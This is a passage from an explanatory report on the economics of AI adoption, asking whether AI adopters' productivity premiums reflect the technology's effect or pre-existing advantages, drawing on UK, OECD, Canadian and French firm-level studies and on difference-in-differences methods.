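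Studies of exporters also raise the possibility that a firm improves its productivity in preparation for exporting, so that part of its early lead comes from the decision to export. Similarly, a company that intends to use machine learning may first clean up its customer records and replace its old software, and both could raise output per worker before it uses any AI. These gains are a benefit of the whole project, but the firm could have had them without the AI, so whether to count them as an effect of AI depends on the question being asked.

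Doms, Dunne and Troske (1997), in *Workers, Wages, and Technology*, found a similar pattern in American plants that used equipment such as programmable controllers, numerically controlled machines and computer-aided design. Plants with more of these technologies had better-educated workers and paid higher wages. But when the researchers followed plants over time, adoption had little connection with increases in skills. The adopting plants had more skilled workforces both before and after adoption.

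*Advanced Technology Adoption* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest evidence on AI itself. Using records that follow American firms over many years, it finds that firms that adopted AI, robotics, cloud computing or specialised software were already large, and already growing faster, before these technologies became widely available. It concludes that adopters are large because of selection, not because the technology expanded their workforces. This finding concerns employment, so it does not show whether adopters also had a lead in output per worker.

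*Advanced Technology Adoption* also warns that selection of this kind undermines simple regressions and event studies, which track outcomes around the date of adoption. A firm that was already growing faster than its rivals would probably have continued to do so without the technology, but comparing growth rates would attribute the difference to the technology.

### Shared causes

A third factor, perhaps a more skilled workforce, can also raise both AI use and productivity without either affecting the other. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, followed Dutch firms and their employees from 2009 to 2020. After firms adopted robots, blue-collar workers in routine jobs had lower earnings and employment, while workers whom the robots did not directly affect gained. About half of these effects came from differences between the workers. Even before buying robots, the adopting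 firms had been hiring people with greater earning potential, especially for jobs that robots do not do. These people would probably have raised output per worker even without the robots. Robots are not AI, but firms that build AI systems also tend to hire skilled staff.

Differences in management could also explain the gap, and the UK has unusually good data on management. The ONS's Management and Expectations Survey asks firms how they respond to problems, how many performance indicators they track, how they set targets, and how they handle promotion, training and underperformance. Coyle and colleagues averaged the answers from 2020 into a score between 0 and 1 and tested whether it predicted AI use in 2023. Their main sample has 411 firms that used AI and 881 that said AI was applicable but had not tried it.

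They estimated a linear probability model, a regression in which the outcome is 1 if the firm uses AI and 0 if it does not:

probability of using AI in 2023 = β × management score in 2020 + γ × log labour productivity in 2020 + controls

The controls are the firm's size band, industry, age band and region. The table gives β and γ for several versions, with t-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) in brackets. A t-statistic above about 2 or below about −2 usually counts as evidence that the true value is not zero, but the threshold is higher here because the study allows for similarities between firms in the same industry.

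| Outcome | Firms | Management score, 2020 (β) | Log labour productivity, 2020 (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI, compared with firms that had not tried it | 1,292 | 0.263 (3.06) | −0.019 (−1.25) |
| Same comparison, firms with several sites | 574 | 0.346 (5.80) | −0.039 (−3.93) |
| Uses AI, compared also with firms that called it not applicable | 3,815 | 0.206 (4.51) | 0.002 (0.36) |
| Plans to adopt AI in 2024, among non-users | 881 | 0.139 (2.03) | 0.019 (1.15) |
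| Uses robotics | 973 | −0.018 (−0.28) | 0.040 (2.46) |

The management score has a standard deviation of 0.163 across firms. In the main sample, a firm that scored one standard deviation higher in 2020 was about 4 percentage points more likely to use AI in 2023 (0.263 × 0.163), when 32% of the firms did. The link came mainly from tracking performance indicators and setting targets. Scores for continuous improvement and employment practices were more weakly linked to AI use, and those links could be due to chance.

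Measuring management three years before AI use makes it less likely that AI improved the scores. AI could still have improved some of them, because the survey first asked about AI in 2023 and some users may have started before 2020. The 881 firms in the fourth row of the table were not using AI, so AI is unlikely to have shaped their scores. The better-managed ones were still more likely to plan on adopting it, though this estimate is smaller and less certain.

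Coyle and colleagues also found no link between a firm's management score and its use of robotics, specialised software or specialised equipment, and a weaker link for cloud computing than for AI. They argue from this that the score does not simply identify firms that are good at everything. They acknowledge that AI was much newer than the other technologies, so the result may reflect the difficulty of adopting something unfamiliar. Nearly every firm in the sample uses cloud computing, so management can hardly predict which ones do.

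The study warns that simple comparisons of adopters and non-adopters may confuse the effect of AI with the quality of the organisation. Its figures suggest that measured management explains only a small part of any productivity gap. The average management score was 0.610 among adopters and 0.586 among non-adopters. If a firm scoring 0.1 higher produced 10% more per worker, this difference of 0.024 would create a gap of about 2.4%. But management, productivity, size, industry, age and region together explain only about 2% of the variation in which of these firms used AI. The rest comes from things the survey did not measure, and any of those that also affect productivity would add to the bias.

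### What the UK study found about earlier productivity

The same data offer a direct test of whether productive firms adopted first. In 2020, the firms that would be using AI in 2023 averaged £268,800 per worker, against £193,500 for those that would not. This looks like a 39% head start. (The paper describes the measure as turnover per employee in one place and value added per worker in another. The size of the figures suggests turnover.)

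The £75,300 head start could be noise, since its margin of error is about ±£160,000. The standard deviation among AI users was £1.6m per worker, six times their mean, so a few extreme firms could have produced the whole gap. In a regression that uses log productivity and adjusts for management, size, industry, age and region, the sign reverses. A firm with twice the productivity of another was about 1.3 percentage points less likely to use AI (a coefficient of −0.019), but this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

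Among firms with several sites, the negative link between productivity in 2020 and later AI use is stronger and statistically significant. The productivity gap is also larger than the coefficient of −0.039 suggests. If log productivity had a standard deviation of 1 in this group, as it roughly does among UK firms generally, future AI users would have been about 16% less productive in 2020 than otherwise similar non-users. The gap would be smaller if the spread were narrower, which is likely after the adjustments. In contrast, more productive firms were more likely to use robotics.

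Unlike with exporting, higher productivity did not make a firm more likely to adopt AI in this UK sample. This may differ elsewhere. Calvino and Fontanelli's OECD figures showed much higher AI adoption among the most productive firms in Italy and Germany, but the figures come from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether productivity or adoption came first.

### Effects on firms that do not adopt

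The definition of the effect assumes that a firm's productivity without AI does not depend on what other firms do. This is often false in a market, because an adopter can affect its competitors, suppliers and customers. Economists call these effects spillovers.

Suppose every firm produces £100,000 per worker and half of them adopt AI. The adopters win customers from the rest, so their output per worker rises to £105,000 and their rivals' falls to £95,000. The gap is £10,000, twice what adopters gained, and the economy has gained nothing. Spillovers can also shrink the gap. If adopters rise to £110,000, and non-adopters rise to £104,000 by copying their methods or buying from them at lower prices, the gap is £6,000, although AI raised productivity in both groups.

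In both cases, the non-adopters' recorded productivity differs from what it would have been if no firm had used AI. Choosing better-matched comparison firms can make this worse, since the firms most similar to an adopter are often its direct competitors.

Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen found spillovers of this kind in their Dutch study of robots. When a firm adopted robots, employment fell at competing firms and wages there rose. They did not study output per worker. But if the competitors shed their less productive jobs, their output per worker could have risen even as they lost business, which would have narrowed the gap between them and the robot users. Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues also point out that a technology's effects on an industry can be very different from its effects on the firms that adopt it.

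### Identical distributions do not show a zero effect

The decomposition also applies when there is no gap. In the UK comparison for 2023, for example, Poquiz and Nguyen found that the productivity curves of AI users and non-users looked almost the same. A gap of zero means that the effect and the selection add up to zero. Both could be zero, or AI could have raised adopters' productivity by 8% when they would otherwise have been 8% behind.

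Less productive firms might have good reasons to adopt AI. A company under pressure to cut costs may try it sooner than one that isn't, and a firm with many routine clerical tasks has low output per worker and plenty to automate. The UK results for firms with several sites are consistent with this. If the later adopters among these firms were less productive than similar firms in 2020, and AI helped them catch up, adopters and non-adopters would have had similar productivity in 2023.

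Adopting AI can also lower productivity at first, because firms may have to retrain staff and redesign their work before they see gains. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses*, call this fall and later rise the productivity J-curve. A survey in 2023 would have found many firms at the bottom of the curve, so an estimate of zero effect would be right for that year but wrong for later years.

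Price cuts can also hide a gain in productivity. The invented firm with a turnover of £10m, purchases of £6m and 50 workers has £80,000 of value added per worker. If AI lets it do the same work with 45 people, and competition forces it to cut its prices by 4%, its turnover falls to £9.6m and its value added to £3.6m, which is still £80,000 per worker. The firm needs 10% fewer people to make the same things, but its accounts show no change in productivity because its customers have received the benefit.

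Identical productivity distributions for adopters and non-adopters count against a large effect. Selection could hide one only by cancelling it at every point from the least productive firms to the most productive, which would be quite a coincidence. It could much more easily cancel an effect of 3% or 5%. Even without selection, identical distributions would show only that the average effect was zero. If AI changed three firms' productivity from 40, 60 and 100 to 60, 100 and 40 respectively, the distribution would stay the same.

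### From a premium to a forecast

Mistaking a gap for an effect matters most when someone multiplies the gap by the size of an economy. *AI adoption and mid-sized firm productivity* (2026), a report by the economics consultancy Cebr for the bank HSBC UK, includes one calculation based on a raw gap between groups of firms and a separate forecast for AI that doesn't use that gap.

Cebr reports a productivity gap between mid-sized and larger firms that has nothing to do with AI. It defines mid-sized firms as those with a turnover between £15m and £300m, excludes finance, and estimates that they produced £72,000 of value added per employee in 2025, compared with £70,500 at larger firms. It multiplies the difference by about 16 million employees and presents the result, £23bn, as the extra output from mid-sized firms' advantage. That would be correct only if the same people and businesses would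 otherwise have had the larger firms' productivity. Firms of different sizes differ in industry and capital, so there is no reason to expect this.

Cebr also estimated the gap indirectly, using average output and employment for each headcount band rather than the productivity of individual mid-sized firms. It combined the bands according to how many firms of each turnover class fall into them. A 2% difference between two averages built this way could easily come from the method. Cebr suggests that the mid-sized firms' growing lead over the national average, from 12% in 2009 to 22% in 2025, partly reflects their greater ability to adopt new technology. The calculation contains no data on technology, so this is a guess about both selection and effect.

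For AI, Cebr used an estimate of the causal effect of adoption rather than the productivity premium of UK adopters. The estimate came from a Bank for International Settlements working paper, which studied more than 12,000 European and American firms between 2019 and 2024 and found that adoption raised revenue per employee by 4%. Cebr then modelled two imaginary mid-sized firms that were identical in 2025. Productivity at the firm that does not adopt AI grows at the long-term trend, while the adopter gains about 1% a year on top of the trend for four years, until it is 4% ahead.

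By the fourth year the adopter has £4.5m more revenue and £1.3m more value added than the non-adopter. These figures match the average turnover of £104m in the report's summary, not the £85m in its modelling section. The comparison is between the same model with and without the 4%. Cebr assumed the adopter's lead, so no data on actual UK adopters' productivity could have changed it.

To reach a national figure, Cebr estimated from the ONS's Business Insights and Conditions Survey that 48% of mid-sized firms used AI in 2025, and that half of these used it to improve their operations. It counted that half, 24% of mid-sized firms, as productive adopters, and projected that their share would rise to 65% by 2030 and 93% by 2040. The summary gives the total gain by 2030 as £105bn in revenue and £31bn in value added.

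This method avoids the selection problem to the extent that the 4% estimate does, but it adds assumptions. The 4% is an average for firms that had adopted by 2024, and Cebr applies it to firms that have not yet adopted, eventually almost all of them. If the firms with most to gain adopted first, the later ones will gain less. The estimate also concerns revenue, and Cebr assumes that value added rises in proportion, which ignores what the firms pay their AI suppliers.

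Some of the totals are inconsistent. The main text gives the gain in value added by 2030 as more than £100bn, or 3.3% of UK GDP, but this appears to be the revenue figure, mislabelled. The summary gives £31bn, which would be about 1% of GDP. The main text also puts the annual gain in 2030 at £400bn, but if all of the roughly 36,000 mid-sized firms gained £4.5m each, the total would be £162bn a year.

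Adding up the firms' gains also assumes that none of the extra revenue is taken from other firms. An adopter that raises its sales by £4.5m may have taken some of that increase from a competitor, but Cebr assumes that non-adopters keep growing at the trend rate however many of their rivals adopt.

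## What remains of the gap after adjusting for other differences

Researchers can adjust for differences between AI adopters and other firms that appear in official records, such as size, age and industry. They usually do this with a regression, which estimates how much more adopters produce per worker than non-adopters of similar size and age in the same industry. The remaining gap combines AI's effect with any earlier difference that isn't in the records.

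### The standard regression

The OECD's *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, which covers 15 countries and surveys from 2017 to 2023, uses a typical version:

log(turnover per worker) = β × AI + size band + age band + industry + year + error

AI equals 1 if the firm uses AI that year and 0 otherwise. Each size band, age band, industry and year has its own adjustment, which the regression estimates together with β. The error is everything else that makes one firm more productive than another.

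β is a difference in logs, so the premium in per cent is e^β − 1. If β is 0.155, adopters produce e^0.155 = 1.168 times as much per worker as comparable non-adopters, or 16.8% more. For small coefficients the conversion hardly matters (0.05 means 5.1%), but a coefficient of 0.31 means 36%.

In the earlier example of software and hospitality firms where AI had no effect, the industry adjustment correctly brings β to zero. When the premium differs between industries, β is a weighted average. Among industries of equal size, those where about half the firms use AI get the most weight, because they offer the most comparisons between users and non-users. With 100 firms in each industry, software (50% adoption) would count about five times as much as hospitality (5%). If AI users were 10 log points ahead in software and 30 in hospitality, β would be 13 log points, although the simple average of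 the two industries is 20. β compares average log productivity, so it does not show whether the premium is larger at the median or among the most productive firms.

A regression adjusts only for the variables it includes, and only as finely as they are measured. A size band of 250 or more employees groups a firm of 300 people with one of 30,000. Most of these regressions treat retail as a single industry, so they may compare an online shop whose warehouse runs on software with a chain of newsagents. The adjustment also doesn't rule out reverse causation, in which higher productivity leads firms to adopt AI.

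### Premiums across 14 countries

The OECD researchers could estimate the AI premium in 14 of their 15 countries. They then controlled for complementary assets, the skills and technology that make AI more useful, with up to four measures: whether the firm employs IT specialists, whether it trains other staff in IT, whether it has fast broadband, and the share of other digital technologies it uses, such as cloud computing, customer-management software and robots. The table converts their coefficients into percentages. An asterisk marks an estimate statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

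| Country | Basic controls | With complementary assets | Assets added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 36%* | 22%* | Other technologies |
| Portugal | 22%* | 8% | Other technologies |
| Canada | 20%* | 6% | All four |
| South Korea | 19%* | 2% | Other technologies |
| Estonia | 19%* | 7% | All four |
| Netherlands | 18%* | 1% | All four |
| Italy | 17%* | 7%* | Other technologies |
| Denmark | 12%* | 2% | Specialists, training, other technologies |
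| Japan | 12% | −7% | Other technologies |
| Germany | 8%* | 3% | Specialists, training (and exporting) |
| France | 8%* | 0% | Other technologies |
| UK | 7% | 2% | Other technologies |
| Israel | 7% | −3% | Broadband, specialists, training |
| Switzerland | 4% | −2% | Specialists, other technologies |

In the paper's summary, the significant premiums range from 7.7% in France to 31% in Belgium. Those percentages are the coefficients multiplied by 100, which is why Belgium's figure is higher in this report.

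The four countries without a statistically significant premium (the UK, Japan, Israel and Switzerland) also have positive estimates, though mostly imprecise ones. The UK's 95% confidence interval runs from −11% to +28%, which includes the premiums of most of the other countries, and Israel's is wider. Japan's survey covered only machine learning, so some users of other kinds of AI were probably counted as non-adopters.

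Of the ten countries with a significant premium, only Belgium and Italy still have one after the researchers control for complementary assets. Both countries had data on only one such asset, the firm's use of other technologies, and not on skills, so better-trained staff could account for some or all of the remaining premium. Canada, Estonia and the Netherlands, the three countries with all four measures of complementary assets, no longer have a significant premium after the controls.

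After adjustment, the average coefficient across the ten countries falls from about 16 log points to between 5 and 6, and none of the ten turns negative. A coefficient that is not statistically significant does not show that the premium is zero, and the range of premiums it can rule out depends on the country's sample. The Dutch estimate uses about 30,000 observations and excludes a premium above roughly 6%, while the Portuguese one is compatible with anything from −3% to +20%. Samples also shrink when a survey asked about skills only in some years. Denmark's falls from 15,598 observations to 4,001, so part of the change in its coefficient may come from having different firms in the sample.

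Some technologies still have a productivity premium after the same controls. Users of big data analysis remained significantly more productive than non-users in several countries, including South Korea, Belgium and the Netherlands, as did users of robots in six countries.

All the premiums above are based on turnover per worker. For Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal, the researchers could link the surveys to company accounts and use value added instead. The coefficients on the five technologies they studied tended to be smaller, but they remained significant in the Netherlands and Portugal. In Belgium, the premiums on big data analysis, connected devices and robots were no longer significant. The paper describes these results without giving the figures.

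A smaller premium on value added than on turnover implies that adopters keep less of each euro of sales as value added than non-adopters in the same industry and size band. They may outsource more work or resell more goods. This is not true everywhere, since Poquiz and Nguyen found that AI users in the UK spent less on bought-in items than non-users. A turnover premium may therefore overstate adopters' productivity lead in some countries and understate it in others.

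### Canada, one step at a time

Statistics Canada's *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms* (2026) summarises a study by Jiang Li and Huju Liu, who pooled surveys from 2019 and 2021, linked them to administrative records on the same businesses, and added controls in stages.

| Controls | AI premium | In log points |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, size, age, capital intensity, ownership, international trade | 16.8% | 15.5 |
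| Also labour productivity before adoption | 10.2% | 9.7 |
| Also R&D, cloud computing, data analytics, robotics and IT training | 5.1% (not significant) | 5.0 |

The second row is the most informative because it controls for the firm's productivity before it adopted AI, which is hard to attribute to AI. Adding this control removes more than a third of the premium. Adopters were therefore already more productive than firms of the same size, age, industry and capital intensity, and a cross-sectional comparison would have included that lead in the estimated effect of AI.

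Adjusting for complementary assets as well removes almost another third of the gap. The shares attributed to earlier productivity and to these assets depend on which is adjusted for first. Firms that were productive early on probably also had more cloud computing and data analytics, so if the assets had been added first, they would have accounted for more of the fall and earlier productivity for less.

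Some of the assets are also closely tied to AI use. Businesses with data analytics were 15 percentage points more likely to use AI than those without, after adjusting for other traits. That is a very large difference, since *AI Adoption and Its Impact on Business Performance* (Li and Liu, 2025) estimates that about 3% of Canadian businesses used AI in 2021. Few adopters can have lacked analytics, so there is little data for estimating AI's separate contribution.

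Li and Liu also tested whether adopters' productivity grew faster and found no significant link over the short term. Their 2025 presentation, which adds the 2023 survey, reports the same for one-year growth and little effect over two to three years. If the 16.8% lead opened up after adoption, adopters' productivity must have grown faster than other firms' at some point. The lack of a significant link is consistent with a lead that existed before adoption, but also with gains that had not yet arrived. *Waiting for Takeoff*, a study of adoption before ChatGPT by the Canadian think tank The Dais, also advises caution about claims of short-term gains.

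The OECD's Canadian estimates provide a rough check. They are for a different year, 2023, and do not adjust for earlier productivity, but the gap still falls from 20% to 6% after adjusting for other differences, much like Li and Liu's.

### French firms that buy AI and firms that build it

A single AI indicator does not distinguish a firm that subscribes to a forecasting tool from one that employs engineers to build its own. Calvino and Fontanelli (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, complementary assets and productivity*, distinguished buying AI from developing it among French firms. They matched a survey of AI use in 2018, covering about 9,000 firms with at least ten employees, with company accounts. About 11.4% of firms used AI. About 9.9% bought it and 3.2% developed it themselves, with more than half of the developers also buying AI.

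Before any adjustment, firms that developed AI averaged €92,000 of value added per worker, compared with €63,000 for firms that did not. The gap was smaller for firms that bought AI, which averaged €68,000, compared with €64,000 for those that did not.

The regressions use value added per worker in 2019. The first adjusts for size, age, industry and region. The second also adjusts for IT specialists, IT training, fast broadband, the number of other business technologies, and the firm's productivity in 2011 (or in its first year, if it was founded later). The baseline year is 2011 because French firms were very unlikely to be using AI then.

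| Group compared with other firms | Basic controls | All controls |
|---|---|---|
| All AI users | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Firms that buy AI | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| Firms that develop AI | 13.3%* | 11.2%* |

After adjustment, only the productivity premium of firms that develop their own AI is significant at the 5% level, and it is barely smaller than before. Calvino and Fontanelli conclude that AI users in general are more productive because productive, highly digital firms choose AI, but that developing AI in-house does raise productivity.

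Another possible explanation is that developers earn more simply because they sell AI to others. To test this, the paper splits users into three groups. Firms that only developed AI, the likeliest sellers, had a premium of 5.7%, which was not significant. Firms that both developed and bought AI had a premium of 16%, significant only at the 10% level, and firms that only bought it had none. The paper presents this as support for the view that developers gain from using their own AI. But the margins of error around 5.7% and 16% overlap heavily, so the test cannot show much about which kind of developer is further ahead.

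The difference between developers and buyers is also less clear than the significance tests suggest. The coefficient is 10.6 log points for developers (standard error 5.3) and 2.2 for buyers (standard error 3.0), and the difference of about 8 points is within the usual margin of error. In the French data, developers still have a productivity premium after the controls, but this does not establish that building AI raises productivity more than buying it.

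Calvino and Fontanelli then tried to correct for selection on unobserved traits. Their model has one equation for whether a firm develops AI and another for its productivity, and it estimates the correlation between the unexplained parts of the two. A positive correlation would mean that firms with hidden advantages tend to develop AI, so an ordinary regression would overstate the productivity premium. With all the controls, the correlation was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimated premium was 18%, significant only at the 10% level, compared with 12% from an ordinary regression on the same firms.

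The model separates the two equations using the share of IT workers in each firm's industry in 2011, which helps predict which firms develop AI. The estimates rely on the assumption that, after controls, this share affects later productivity only through AI development. That is debatable, because industries with many IT workers may have become more productive in the 2010s for reasons unrelated to AI.

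### The UK's 19% premium is not an AI premium

In March 2025 the Office for National Statistics reported that technology adopters in the UK had 19% higher turnover per worker in 2023 than non-adopters, after adjusting for management practices, industry, region and other characteristics. An adopter here is any firm that uses at least one of five technologies: cloud computing, specialised software, specialised equipment, robotics or AI. The 19% is therefore not an estimate for AI adopters alone.

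Since 69% of firms used cloud computing and 9% used AI, at least 69% were technology adopters, and at most 13% of those adopters used AI. The 19% comes mostly from comparing firms that have cloud systems or specialised software with firms that have none of the five technologies.

The premium for AI alone was not significant even at the 10% level, while cloud computing had a significant premium of 12%. The technologies are highly correlated, so it is hard to assign a premium to any one of them. Among AI users, 91% also had cloud computing, 83% had specialised software, and only 4% used none of the other four technologies.

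Overlap with other technologies does not fully explain why the AI premium is not statistically significant. The OECD's UK estimate, which uses the same 2023 survey, is a 7% premium that is not significant even in the basic version, which leaves out the other technologies. Adding managers' qualifications and education did not change that result.

The premium also does not rise with every technology a firm adds. Firms with exactly one of the five had 16% higher turnover per worker than firms with none, and firms with two had 23% higher, but a fourth technology was associated with no further increase on average. Even if all of these associations were causal, a firm that already had cloud computing, software and equipment could not expect another 19% from adding AI.

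Before any adjustment, about 10% of firms in this survey's top quarter by turnover per worker used AI, compared with 6% in the bottom quarter. If log productivity has a standard deviation of 1, this implies that AI users were around 20 log points more productive than non-users. That gap is wider than Poquiz and Nguyen's nearly identical curves suggest, perhaps because of differences in weighting.

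### Two explanations for a premium that shrinks

In the Canadian, French and OECD studies, the AI premium falls sharply when researchers control for skills and other technologies. One explanation is confounding, in which firms with good software and skilled staff are more productive anyway and also more likely to use AI, so the controls remove a difference that AI did not cause. Alternatively, firms may buy software and train staff because they want to use AI, in which case the controls remove part of the effect of adoption.

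The two explanations can produce exactly the same data. Suppose, for example, that firms with cloud systems and trained staff produce £120,000 per worker and firms without them produce £100,000, whether or not they use AI.

| | Firms | With cloud systems and trained staff | Average output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 100 | 80 | £116,000 |
| Non-users | 100 | 30 | £106,000 |

Labour productivity is 9% higher in firms that use AI than in firms that don't. The gap is zero in a regression that controls for cloud systems and training, because users and non-users that match on both produce the same amount per worker.

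If all 80 well-equipped AI users had their systems and training before they considered AI, the regression's estimate of zero is correct. Suppose instead that only 30 of them would have had these assets anyway, the same number as among the non-users, and that the other 50 acquired them in order to use AI. Productivity at each of those 50 firms rose from £100,000 to £120,000 per worker. The decision to adopt AI then raised average productivity among users by £10,000, which is the entire gap, but the regression still gives zero.

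Even then, whether the £10,000 counts as an effect of AI depends on the question. A company deciding whether to start an AI project, with everything the project involves, should count it, but a company that already has the systems should expect no gain from adding AI. A single coefficient cannot measure both effects, and studies do not always specify which one they estimate.

Controlling for assets that firms bought because of AI can also make AI look harmful. Suppose that firms that would have had the assets anyway are also better managed and produce £130,000 per worker instead of £120,000. Among well-equipped firms, the AI users would then include 30 of these better-managed firms and 50 that bought the assets because of AI and produce £120,000 per worker, for an average of £123,750. All 30 non-users would have had the assets anyway and produce £130,000, so the regression would show AI users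 about 5% behind.

A third possibility is that AI raises productivity only in firms that already have the right assets. Statistics Canada takes this view, describing complementary investments as critical to realising AI's potential. Testing it requires a separate coefficient for AI users that have the assets, as in the Danish production-function study that the OECD paper describes. A regression that only controls for the assets gives an average premium over both kinds of firm. If AI added 10% at the well-equipped firms in the example and nothing elsewhere, that premium would be about 6%.

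Researchers interpret similar results differently. The OECD researchers emphasise that firms benefiting from AI tend to have already been highly digital. Calvino and Fontanelli also favour selection as the explanation, but acknowledge that firms may invest in complementary IT after adopting AI.

The balance between the two explanations probably varies by asset. Among UK firms with cloud computing in 2023, only 11% used AI, and among those with specialised software only 12% did. Most of these firms must have bought the technology for other reasons, which suggests that it usually came before AI. Broadband and accounting software are similar. IT training and data analytics are more likely to be part of an AI project. Big data analysis is a particular problem because it is part of the OECD's measure of digital intensity, and firms often do it with machine learning. If a survey asks about both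 big data analysis and AI, the control for digital intensity may include some of the same activity as the AI question.

### Data that would separate the two explanations

It would help most to know when each firm started using AI and when it bought its cloud systems, hired its IT specialists and trained its staff. Researchers could then control only for the assets a firm had before it adopted AI. If the premium disappeared with those controls, confounding would be the better explanation. If it shrank only after researchers added investments made during or after adoption, those investments would be part of how AI adoption raised productivity.

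Existing surveys rarely show whether a firm had the complementary assets before it adopted AI. Most of the OECD's national surveys draw a new sample each time and ask which technologies a firm uses now, not when it first used them. In the French study, the data on AI use and the complementary assets come from the same survey and mostly describe 2018. The Canadian records are more promising because they link the 2019, 2021 and 2023 surveys to annual business data from 2011 to 2023, but they can show whether a firm adopted analytics or AI first only if it appears in more than one survey.

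The date of an investment would not always show whether a firm made it for AI. A firm may move its data to the cloud in 2019 because it plans to use AI in 2021, and controlling for assets held in 2020 would then remove part of the effect of that plan. Asking firms why they made each investment would help, as would examining project budgets. Researchers could also look at firms that bought the same systems for an AI project and then cancelled the AI part, though these firms are unlikely to be typical. In Denmark, adopters increased their share of technical staff both before and after they adopted AI, which suggests that confounding and investment for AI can occur in the same firms.

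Until such data exist, controls measured before firms adopted AI are safer than controls measured at the same time, because a firm's productivity in 2011 cannot be a result of AI it installed in 2018. In the Canadian study, the fall in the gap from 16.8% to 10.2% is therefore fairly clear evidence of selection, while the further fall to 5.1% could be selection, part of AI's effect or both. If adopters and other firms differed in no other way, the combined benefit of AI and the investments that went with it would be between 5% and 10%.

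### Differences that the controls miss

Adopters and non-adopters also differ in ways that adoption dates would not reveal. The surveys do not record how good a firm's data are, how ambitious its managers are, or whether it can charge more than its competitors. Most also lack the management scores that Coyle and colleagues linked to AI adoption in the UK. Once the measured traits are controlled for, an unmeasured trait inflates the premium by its effect on productivity multiplied by how much more common it is among adopters.

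IT specialists give a rough idea of how large a hidden difference would have to be to explain the AI developers' remaining premium of 10.6 log points. Among French firms, 59% of those that developed AI had IT specialists, compared with 16% of the others. Having them goes with about 10 log points of extra productivity, so the 43-point difference corresponds to roughly 4 log points. Unmeasured traits would together need to account for about two and a half times as much to explain the whole remaining premium, which is a lot for a single trait but not for several. The lower end of the margin of error is also close to zero, so a much smaller hidden difference would make the premium statistically insignificant.

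Controlling for a trait removes only some of the confounding if the trait is measured crudely. The French survey records only whether a firm has IT specialists, so a firm with one technician looks the same as a firm with 200 engineers. Among firms that answer yes, those with more engineers are probably both more productive and more likely to develop AI. Some of the remaining premium could come from this difference, and adding more yes-or-no questions would not remove it.

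Errors in recording AI use bias the estimated premium downwards instead, and controls can make this worse. Suppose 2% of firms that do not use AI report by mistake that they do. Among highly digital firms, where 20% really use AI, about 7% of recorded adopters would be mistakes. Among firms with little technology, where only 2% use it, about half would be. A regression that compares firms within each group gives weight to the second comparison, where mistakes hide more of the gap between users and non-users, so the estimated premium shrinks even if AI works equally well everywhere. Some of the fall in the premium that researchers attribute to complementary assets may be due to these errors.

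## Following the same firms before and after they adopt

The productivity premium that Li and Liu estimated for Canadian AI adopters shrank by more than a third once they adjusted for firms' productivity before adoption. Researchers with several years of data on the same firms can test more directly whether adopters' lead over non-adopters grew after adoption. A lead of 20% both before and after would suggest that AI had little to do with it.

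### Comparing changes instead of levels

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in non-adopters' output per worker from the change in adopters' output per worker over the same period. In this invented example, the adopters start using AI in 2022.

| Output per worker | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | £60,000 | £69,000 | +£9,000 |
| Non-adopters | £50,000 | £55,000 | +£5,000 |
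| Gap | £10,000 | £14,000 | +£4,000 |

A survey in 2024 would show adopters 25% ahead, but they were already 20% ahead in 2021. The difference-in-differences estimate is £4,000, the amount by which the gap widened. In general,

estimate = average effect of AI on adopters + (adopters' change without AI − non-adopters' change)

Any lasting advantage, such as a better location, appears in both years and cancels out. The bracket is zero if, without adopting AI, the adopters' output per worker would have changed by as much as the non-adopters' did. This condition, called the parallel trends assumption, allows the two groups to differ in how productive they are, but not in how much their productivity would have changed without AI.

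The assumption also depends on whether growth is measured in pounds or percentages. In the example, the non-adopters grew by 10%. If adopters would also have grown by 10% without AI, they would have reached £66,000, and the effect of AI is £3,000 (4.5%) instead of £4,000. When the groups start from different levels, trends cannot be parallel in both pounds and percentages unless neither group would have changed. Most studies use logs, so they assume that both groups would have grown by the same percentage without AI.

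With many firms and years, researchers estimate the effect in a regression:

log(output per worker) = firm effect + year effect + β × (adopter × after adoption) + error

The firm effect is a separate constant for each firm, which absorbs the firm's unchanging characteristics. The year effect absorbs shocks common to all firms, such as a recession. The coefficient β is the difference-in-differences estimate.

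The regression can misestimate the effect of AI when firms adopt in different years. Suppose that AI raises a firm's productivity by 2% a year for several years after adoption, and that firm A adopts in 2019 and firm B in 2022. The regression partly uses A as a comparison for B in 2022, because A's status did not change that year. Both firms gain 2% that year, so this comparison shows no effect. Newer methods avoid this by comparing new adopters only with firms that have not adopted.

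### Checking for parallel trends

Researchers cannot observe how adopters would have grown without AI, but they can check how those firms grew before adoption. If adopters' productivity was already rising faster than other firms', the estimated effect of AI probably includes some growth that would have happened anyway. To check for this, an event study estimates the gap between the groups separately for each year before and after adoption. The estimates for the years before adoption should be close to zero if the groups were growing at similar rates.

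Passing this test is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the margin of error on the earlier difference in growth is ±1 percentage point a year, the test can easily miss an advantage of 1 point a year. That advantage would add up to a 3% gap over three years, about as large as most of the effects in the studies below.

The other common safeguard is matching, which pairs each adopter with a non-adopter that looked similar beforehand, often using a propensity score, the estimated probability that a firm with given traits adopts AI. Rice and Guerrini (2026) show why matching can matter in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*. They examined 13,331 listed companies in more than 90 countries from 2010 to 2025, using transcripts of the calls in which managers discuss quarterly results with investors. A language model judged whether each relevant sentence showed the company using or investing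 in AI, and it agreed with human labels on 87% of 500 test sentences. Companies counted as adopters once they had such evidence in two consecutive quarters.

Before adopting, the 2,756 adopters were larger than other companies and growing faster. Their average log employment was 0.5 standard deviations higher, their revenue 0.2 higher and their assets about 0.15 higher. Rice and Guerrini paired adopters with non-adopters in the same broad sector and quarter, using 15 measures of size, growth, profitability and debt from the previous two years. After matching, no difference exceeded 0.1 standard deviations. Employment had also grown at similar rates in the two groups over the quarters before adoption. But the matched sample contains only 1,296 of the adopters, so its results may not hold for the rest.

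### What the method still misses

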